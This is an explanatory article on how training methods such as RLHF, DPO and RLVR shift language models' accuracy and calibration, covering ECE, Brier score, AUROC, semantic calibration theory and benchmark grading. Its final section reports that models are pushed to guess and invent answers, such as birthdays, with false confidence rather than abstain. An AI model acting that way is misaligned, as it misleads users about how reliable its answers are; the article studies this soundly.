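# Training interventions that change accuracy and calibration in different directions

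## What accuracy and calibration measure, and how they come apart

A language model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct on a given test. Its calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Training that raises accuracy may leave calibration unchanged or make it worse, and some methods that improve calibration reduce accuracy.

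The difference between accuracy and calibration matters to anyone who has to act on a model's answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One assigns low confidence to most of its errors, so a user can send those answers to a person for checking. The other assigns its errors the same confidence as its correct answers, so the user can't use confidence to decide which ones to check.

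Training could improve accuracy while worsening calibration even before chatbots. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer image classifier whose error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss. They wrote that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". A much older 5-layer design was less accurate, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy.

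### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply target answers and train the model to give them higher probability. This is usually called instruction tuning when the targets are replies to instructions. Preference training steers the model toward answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model.

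Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a checker that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples several responses to the same question and makes each one more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs or probabilities, and it is on-policy when the teacher grades text that the student wrote.

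### Definitions and formulas

A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value in the range and most values turn up once or never. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model lies on its diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the plot down to one number:

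ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the direction by measuring overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, with the sign included.

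Calibration alone is a low bar. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a classifier that faces equal numbers of dogs and cats and outputs 50% for every picture. It is perfectly calibrated and useless. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a direct reading as a probability:

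AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so raising its confidence by the same amount on every answer changes its calibration but leaves its AUROC the same. A tie between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as half, so a model with the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5, which is chance.

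The Brier score responds to both properties. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability and gains nothing by shading it up or down. In work on weather forecasts in 1973, A. H. Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. For confidence in a model's top answer, the version in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019), with a for overall accuracy, amounts to

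Brier = Σₘ (nₘ/N)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/N)(accₘ − a)² + a(1 − a)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. (The split is exact when all the answers in a bin share one confidence.) Reliability is, confusingly, a measure of miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution is large when some bins hold mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones; it is the Brier score's own version of discrimination. Uncertainty is the score that a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy would get, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as a benchmark: a useful forecast has more resolution than miscalibration, and so scores below it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to strictly proper scores in general, for any finite number of outcomes.

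### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training, with 60% confidence in every answer. After training, it gets 75 right, with 95% confidence in every answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2275 |
| Reliability (miscalibration) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
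| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calibration got worse after training, but the Brier score improved and discrimination stayed at chance. The Brier score improved because higher accuracy reduced the uncertainty term by 0.0525, while miscalibration added only 0.04. The net improvement was just 0.0125. At 98% confidence, the Brier score after training would have been 0.2404, slightly worse than before.

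A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence has improved. A table in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the score's mixing of calibration and accuracy as a drawback. The score can even get worse when accuracy improves and calibration stays perfect. If a model goes from 30% right at 30% confidence to 50% right at 50% confidence, its Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, because uncertainty is greatest when half the answers are right. One correction is the Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses on questions from prediction markets. It measures the improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate and equals 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty term). In the worked example, it falls from 0 to about −0.21, which means that after training a user would do better to ignore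 the model's confidence and assume every answer has a 75% chance of being right.

### When ECE moves and confidence does not

Now suppose that the model attaches 100% confidence to every answer, both before training and after. All the answers fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 1, so

ECE = 1 − accuracy.

If a model always reports 100% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.25. This improvement comes entirely from the accuracy gain, since the confidence is still constant and carries no information about any particular answer. The Brier score falls by the same amount because it also equals 1 minus accuracy. Of the three metrics, only AUROC, which stays at 0.5, shows that confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for a model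 with constant confidence q and accuracy a: ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). As long as q is above both a and one half, higher accuracy improves both scores even though confidence hasn't changed.

Real models come close to this limit. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose from 67.49% to 73.67%, and ECE fell from 29.91 to 24.39 points. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 97 before training and 98 after, as expected if the model's confidence is always near 100%. The plotted confidences did cluster near 100% both before and after training, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE largely to the higher accuracy.

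As one remedy, Yang and colleagues propose reweighting one model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other's, and then computing ECE. For the always-certain model, each right answer after training gets a weight of 0.60/0.75 and each wrong one 0.40/0.25, which returns its ECE to 0.40, its value before training. The same weights give the model of the worked example an ECE of 0.35 instead of 0.20. Yang and colleagues also offer a stricter comparison, which keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their experiments, this retained a median of 78% of the questions. It seems the more natural control for a before-and-after study of training, although it drops the questions on which training changed whether the answer was right.

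*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern, that ECE can fall "trivially" as accuracy improves during reinforcement learning. It adds positive calibration error (PCE), which uses the same sum as ECE but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.20, but its PCE is 0.10 because PCE leaves out the underconfident half. PCE therefore measures overconfidence better in a model that errs in both directions. But if a model is overconfident in every bin, PCE and ECE both equal mean confidence minus accuracy, so both fall as accuracy rises unless confidence rises at least as much. When accuracy is rising, a rise in PCE is therefore much stronger evidence of a change in calibration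 than a fall is.

ECE can also fall to almost zero while confidence stops carrying information about individual predictions. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) estimated a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 held-out pictures and used that estimate as the confidence for every later prediction. The predictions didn't change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%, but ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) by one fitted number, reduced ECE only to 0.026. However, the constant-confidence method raised the Brier score, summed here over all possible labels, from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling lowered it slightly. A comparison using only accuracy and ECE would therefore have ranked the constant-confidence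 method first. Chidambaram and Ge also point out that AUROC can detect this problem.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a milder version of this in published work. The method replaces the probability of each class with the success rate of its bin, one class at a time, and it had looked excellent when judged by a calibration metric alone. Resin reran it on seven image classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score to about a seventh, but the whole score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%.

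Recalibration that preserves the ranking of the predictions also cannot improve discrimination, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes of the common logistic method. In the worked example, the miscalibration is easy to fix by mapping 95% to 75%, but this leaves the AUROC at 0.5.

### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model has at least three confidence signals, whereas a classifier has one obvious one. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice letter, this is a single number. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the token probabilities and often take the geometric mean so that the score isn't lower just because the answer is longer. Agreement among samples is how often the most common answer appears when the model is asked the same question many times.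 Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for one. There are also hybrids such as P(True), where the researcher shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the token "True".

Token probability, agreement across samples, and stated confidence are different quantities and can disagree. A model that reasons at length before answering a multiple-choice question may give its final letter a token probability of 99% in every sample, because the reasoning has already settled the answer, even though the letter differs from one sample to the next. With free-form answers, the probability is spread over many wordings of the same claim, a complication that the theory of semantic calibration addresses. Stated confidence is itself generated text, so it can follow the habits of confident prose in the training data regardless of the underlying probabilities.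 *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that simple classifiers using a model's internal activations separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The paper calls this a "readout failure", meaning that the information exists inside the model but does not reach the number it writes.

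*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured models' stated confidence and token probability on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. These gaps may not be typical, because the models were weak and the test was difficult.

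The best confidence signal depends on the metric. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among samples from gpt-4.1-mini had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). Stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to leave unanswered, and a combination of signals had the lowest ECE. With so few questions, the intervals overlap widely and the ordering could easily change.

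Measured calibration also depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, changing only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong stayed fixed. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change affected how the answers ranked by token confidence as well as the scale of the scores. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE. This is a hazard for studies of training, because researchers often prompt a base model and its post-trained successor in different formats, and part of the difference they measure may come from the prompt.

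### Bins and test questions

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which can make it too high or too low. Wide bins hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a binned estimate can never exceed the true calibration error. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, they found an error of about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

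With a small test, the opposite happens, and ECE comes out too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 60% confidence, usually the number of right answers won't be exactly six. The average gap in such a bin is about 0.12, and because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated perfectly calibrated classifiers and found that the usual estimate was most biased for these models. Bins with equal numbers of answers did better than bins of equal width. According to the analysis in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the bias of the binned estimate shrinks with the cube root of the test's size, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions. This is a reason to be wary of small differences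 in ECE on a contest with thirty problems. The bias matters less on larger tests. Kim and Kang, with at least 734 questions in each setting, found that changing the estimator moved the ECE gap between two signals by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the prompt moved it by 0.287.

The choice of questions matters more. In a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% against 79% correct overall. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In a task that varied only difficulty, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that their guess was within a set number of years. For the narrowest range, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but only 9.6% of guesses fell within it. Psychologists have found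 the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence as they get easier.

As training improves a model, the same test becomes easier for it, so any gain in accuracy should change calibration somewhat, even if the training did not act on confidence. Results on familiar questions also may not carry over to new ones. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration degrades when the test data differ from the training data, even where accuracy is partly preserved.

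### What a study has to report

To show that training changed accuracy and calibration in different directions, a study needs at least five numbers, measured on the same questions before and after training: accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, a proper score such as the Brier score, and AUROC. Researchers most often leave out mean confidence, and Kim and Kang's results show why it is needed. The average ECE of their token scores was almost the same under both prompts (0.309 and 0.308), which on its own would have suggested that the prompt made no difference, but the scores were mostly too low under one prompt and too high in every setting under the other.

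Together, the five metrics distinguish cases that look alike. If accuracy rises and ECE falls while mean confidence and AUROC stay the same, ECE fell because the model got more answers right. If accuracy rises but mean confidence rises more, in a model that was calibrated or already overconfident, ECE rises too, so accuracy improves while calibration worsens. A change in AUROC shows that training also changed how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which rescaling the confidence afterwards would not fix. The Brier score helps identify a model that achieves a low ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

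Studies should also report how they measured accuracy and calibration. Kim and Kang ask for the full prompt, the rule for marking an answer correct, the bins, and paired intervals for any difference. When they required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, although the model had not changed. A study of stated confidence should also report the share of replies from which it could extract a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that in some conditions 20% to 25% of replies contained no readable confidence, and an average over the rest would have left them out without telling the reader.

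Few benchmarks publish even two of the five measures. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, is an exception. Scale Labs ranks models on it by accuracy but also lists each model's calibration error, calculated from the confidence the model states in its answers.

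## Theory: why predicting text calibrates a model and maximizing reward need not

Suppose a model can't tell apart a large batch of questions, each with three possible answers. The first answer is right for 60% of the questions, the second for 30% and the third for 10%, so everything the model has learned justifies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. What the model should output depends on how its developers score it.

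Base models learn by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives the three answers probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss over the batch is

loss = −0.6 ln q₁ − 0.3 ln q₂ − 0.1 ln q₃

The average log loss is lowest, at about 0.90, when the model's probabilities exactly match the three answers' true frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and it penalizes false certainty heavily. If the model gives 0.98 to the first answer and 0.01 to each of the others, the average loss is 1.85.

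Now replace log loss with a checker that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks its answer at random according to its output probabilities, the expected reward is

reward = 0.6 q₁ + 0.3 q₂ + 0.1 q₃

Every bit of probability moved to the first answer raises this sum, so the best policy is to give the first answer every time.

| | Lowest log loss | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
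| Output probabilities | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Accuracy when sampling | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in the top answer | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Accuracy when sampling rises by 14 points to 60%, but the model has learned nothing new about the questions. The original model would also have scored 60% if a user had always taken its most likely answer. The model's confidence was correct before and is now 40 points too high. Log loss trained the output probabilities as a forecast, but the reward trains them only as a way to choose answers. Always giving the most likely answer earns the highest expected reward, and the model gets no reward for keeping probabilities that reflect how often that answer is wrong.

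The example covers token probability and agreement among samples, but not stated confidence. A model could give the first answer every time and still write "60%" after it. If the checker scores only the answer, training gives the model no reason to change that number or to keep it accurate. The example also assumes that the model doesn't learn to tell the questions apart. If it did, it could be right every time, and 100% confidence would be correct.

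Developers often restrain this kind of sharpening with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form:

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

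If the calibrated model is the reference and the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then with β = 1, confidence in the top answer is about 0.68 and accuracy when sampling is 0.49. With β = 0.1, they are about 0.97 and 0.59. A strong penalty therefore keeps most of the calibration and gives up most of the gain in reward, but any finite β still changes the probabilities. DPO targets a distribution of the same form, with a reward implied by the preference pairs. Some RLVR runs, including those by Ma and colleagues, use no KL penalty.

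### Calibration over meanings

In the example, each answer had one probability. A real model spreads its probability over different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Training on the next token often calibrates the total probability of these phrasings, though it isn't obvious that it should. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

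A function first sorts a model's responses into classes by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as one class. The model's semantic confidence on a question is the share of its sampled responses in the most common class. Its semantic accuracy is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. Semantic calibration is ordinary calibration applied to these two quantities.

Suppose a model is not semantically calibrated. On questions where its semantic confidence is c = 0.7, the top class is right only a = 0.6 of the time. Multiply the probability of every response in the top class by exp(ε), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and the average log loss changes by

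−aε + ln(1 − c + c·exp(ε))

At ε = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, or 0.1, so a small negative ε lowers the loss. The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.023 lower per question, when the model's confidence has dropped to 0.6. Such a small reduction suggests why calibration might be only approximate in practice, but the reduction is zero only when c equals a.

Nakkiran and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 7) is that a model is perfectly calibrated over a given set of classes exactly when it is locally loss-optimal with respect to them. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of the kind just described lowers its average log loss. Each adjustment picks a number between −1 and 1 for each confidence level and scales the top class's probability by that number's exponential. The proof uses the slope above to show that if no adjustment helps, c must equal a at every confidence level.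 The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of sorting responses, including ways unrelated to meaning. An approximate version also holds, so a model that is close to locally loss-optimal is also close to calibrated.

The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to reach that conclusion, and they don't fully prove either.

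They assume that a base model has no easy improvements left, because pretraining should already have found any adjustment that would lower the loss and that the model could readily learn. An earlier theorem about training slightly larger networks partly supports this, but for language models it remains an assumption. It is a fairly weak assumption, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible at anything.

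They also have to say when an adjustment is easy to learn, and here the difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its very first token. The required change turns out to be simple. With τ for the number picked at the model's current confidence, each possible next token has its probability multiplied by

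1 + (exp(τ) − 1) × g

and then rescaled, where g is the chance that the response will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. To take the confidence in Paris from 0.7 to 0.6, the model lowers the probability of opening with "Paris" by a seventh and raises the probability of opening with "Rome" by a third. It leaves "The" alone if a response that opens with "The" is still 70% likely to end in Paris.

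So the model must be able to compute g. In particular, before it writes anything, it must have some estimate of how likely it is to arrive at the answer Paris, though it does not need to know whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment once it has the values of g, so the adjustment is easy to represent. They conjecture that gradient descent also learns it easily.

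The argument also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is broad enough to cover ordinary tests, but they name TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, as an exception. On such questions a base model can match the text very well and still be confidently wrong, because log loss calibrates it to what the text says next, which matches the truth only where the text is usually right.

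The account leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. RLHF, DPO and RLVR can break calibration because they don't optimize log loss; SFT does, so the account still covers it. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, can break calibration even in a base model, because the model can't predict its final answer before reasoning. The predictions about post-training and chain of thought mean only that the mechanism no longer applies, not that calibration must fail, and they leave open whether a miscalibrated model would be overconfident or underconfident.

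### Tests of the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they showed the model five worked examples and sampled 50 responses. They asked the model to respond with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They extracted final answers from the mathematics responses mostly by simple text matching, and used another language model to group the factual responses by meaning.

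Nearly all of the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration differed little between the two styles, which fits the idea that it depends on the meaning of the answer rather than its wording. Across base models answering directly, calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, so even a weak model can be well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so this result may be specific to semantic confidence.

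Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The comparison is confounded, as usual, because post-trained models differ from their base models in several ways at once. Nakkiran and colleagues also formatted the prompts differently, using a chat template for the post-trained models. Kim and Kang's results on prompts suggest that this formatting could explain some of the difference in calibration.

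A comparison within one family is more informative. Mistral-7B has a publicly released SFT version and another version trained with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. The account implies this pattern, since SFT minimizes log loss and DPO does not. But this is only one lineage, and the DPO stage changed both the training data and the objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

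With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident on mathematics problems rather than overconfident. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, gets the right answer 30 times, and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other 20 attempts. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it, measured as its share of the attempts, is only 60%. If this happens on most problems, semantic accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Base models on GSM8K behaved much like this. They were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the underconfidence came from the reasoning and not from the mathematics.

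When post-trained models reasoned at length, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. From the three-answer example alone, we would expect overconfidence on both. The hard-easy effect could explain the difference, although Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test that.

They also tested their mechanism more directly. If calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers, a model that can easily learn to predict them should be well calibrated. They sampled 50 answers per GSM8K question from a Qwen2.5 base model, then fine-tuned the model to produce those answers without reasoning first. For this they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights. The targets were the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the test needs no answer key. They then measured the KL divergence between the base model's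 actual distribution of answers and the fine-tuned model's prediction of it.

They did this for five model sizes and three response styles, which gave 15 points. Models that could predict their own answers well had low calibration error, as expected. However, the points with high divergence were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in full sentences. So the correlation mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which the main results had already shown. The smallest model's full-sentence run is the only case the probe identified beyond this difference, and a test with more such cases would be much stronger evidence.

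The account also helps explain why base language models differ from the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues, whose accuracy improved while their log loss got worse. People who train classifiers often care mainly about the error rate and keep training after the log loss on held-out data has started to rise, whereas people who pretrain language models watch that loss and stop before it rises. On this view, training past the point of lowest loss made the classifiers miscalibrated, and a long enough SFT run on a small dataset could presumably do the same to a language model.

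### Two propositions about reinforcement learning

The work on semantic calibration explains why a calibration guarantee no longer holds under reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues try to prove the stronger claims that RLVR inherently produces overconfidence and that improving accuracy and improving calibration push an overconfident model in opposite directions. Their proofs do not fully establish either claim.

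Their Proposition 4.1 is false as written. It concerns a single question and a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response. According to the proposition, unless training also rewards variety, any policy that maximizes expected correctness puts all of its probability on one response. But expected correctness is the total probability of the correct responses, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between two correct derivations scores 1, as does a policy that always writes the same one. In the appendix proof, they note that any distribution over correct responses reaches the maximum, but then consider only the corner solutions, where one response has all the probability. Which of the optimal policies training arrives at depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

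How much this matters depends on the confidence signal. Ma and colleagues compute token confidence as the probability of the whole response. A policy that spread its probability evenly over a thousand wordings of a correct solution would always be right, but its token confidence would be about 0.001, so it would look extremely underconfident. Agreement on the final answer doesn't have this problem if every correct response ends in the same answer, because every optimal policy then has 100% agreement, however many wordings it uses.

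But an optimal policy in this setting is also right 100% of the time, so its full confidence is justified. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues add that a policy's near-certainty will carry over to slightly different questions, where the same response may be wrong. This is plausible and may well account for most overconfidence in practice, but they argue it in a few lines and don't prove it. The three-answer example shows more directly how overconfidence can arise when a model can't tell questions apart.

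Proposition 4.2 describes when the two goals conflict. Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to a response. For one question, the policy's accuracy r is the average of R, and its average confidence c is the average of φ. According to the proposition, if the model is overconfident (c > r) and correct responses tend to carry higher confidence (R and φ have positive covariance), then the direction in which accuracy rises fastest and the direction in which calibration improves fastest have a negative inner product, meaning that they are more than 90 degrees apart. This inner product comes from natural-gradient methods and measures a step by how much it changes the model's outputs.

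The trouble is in Appendix A.2. Calibration loss compares c with r, and both of them change when the model's parameters change. The proof differentiates c and leaves out the term for r. It cites an "Assumption 3" at that step, but the proposition lists only two assumptions. With squared loss, (c − r)², and r held fixed, the inner product is

−2(c − r) × Cov(R, φ)

which is negative, as claimed. With r allowed to move, it becomes

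−2(c − r) × (Cov(R, φ) − Var(R))

When R is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals Var(R) times the difference between the average confidence of correct responses and that of wrong ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most 1, and the covariance is at most the variance. The second expression is therefore never negative for an overconfident model. It is positive whenever accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, because a difference of exactly 1 would require full confidence in every correct response and none in any wrong one. In that case c would equal r, and the model would not be overconfident.

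A model that gets a question right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong, has an overall confidence of 0.91. The variance of R is 0.24, and its covariance with confidence is 0.024. The inner product is about −0.015 with the target held fixed and about +0.134 with the target moving. A small step toward higher accuracy raises accuracy ten times as fast as confidence, so the gap between them narrows. The same effect lowered ECE for Yaldiz and colleagues on CommonsenseQA.

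Both versions of the calculation assume that the policy can change the probability of each response separately. The correction also requires every reward to be exactly 0 or 1. The appendix allows any reward between 0 and 1, and with partial credit the covariance can exceed the variance, so a conflict is possible again.

The proposition's two assumptions contradict each other if φ is the probability of the whole response. No correct response can have a probability above r, because r is the total probability of all correct responses. So if average confidence is above r, the wrong responses must have higher probabilities on average than the correct ones, which makes the covariance negative. The proposition makes better sense for stated confidence, where the number is part of the response.

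The calculation with r fixed still applies to training methods that compare the model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy and treat that accuracy as a constant. Such a method can lower average confidence by making high-confidence responses less likely, which also lowers accuracy because those responses are right more often. This is a good reason to reward the answer and the stated confidence separately, as Ma and colleagues' proposed method, DCPO, does, but it doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in general. Even where the two gradients oppose each other, a model that writes its answer before its confidence can in principle correct the confidence without changing the answer, so the case for a trade-off in practice has to rest on training runs.

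### Guessing, abstaining and how tests are graded

The discussion so far has assumed that the model must answer. It could also say "I don't know", and whether it does depends on how that reply is rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable in a base model, and that standard grading then discourages models from abstaining.

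The pretraining half uses the same slope as the argument about semantic calibration. Each plausible text is either valid or an error, and the model gives some of these texts a probability above a certain threshold. The difference between the total probability that the model gives the texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution is called δ. Scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down changes the log loss at a rate of exactly δ, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have δ near zero. A δ near zero is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE, since it checks calibration at only one threshold.

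Kalai and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the error rate of any base model:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid texts / errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would fail to tell valid texts from errors in an even mix of the two. Birthdays are the standard example. They follow no pattern a model could learn, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. A model with small δ must then make up some birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the bound implies that the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstentions.

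The bound also implies that a base model that makes no such errors must have a large δ. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a very poor model of the text it learned from. δ measures how well the model matches the distribution of text, which is different from how well calibrated it is on the answers it gives. A model that answers only the questions it knows, with full confidence, and declines the rest can be perfectly calibrated on its answers and still have a large δ, so honesty need not conflict with this second kind of calibration.

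After pretraining, nothing in the statistics prevents a model from abstaining. The second half of the argument is that models still guess because tests reward it. Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is better if there is any chance of being right, even 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade this way. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details. Humanity's Last Exam is among the nine because its main score is accuracy.

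Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) In the three-answer example, the model should answer when the target is 0.5, where it expects 0.2 points, and abstain when the target is 0.75, where it would expect to lose 0.6. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it gets this decision right at every target. An evaluator can check this by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different targets, without asking the model for a number.

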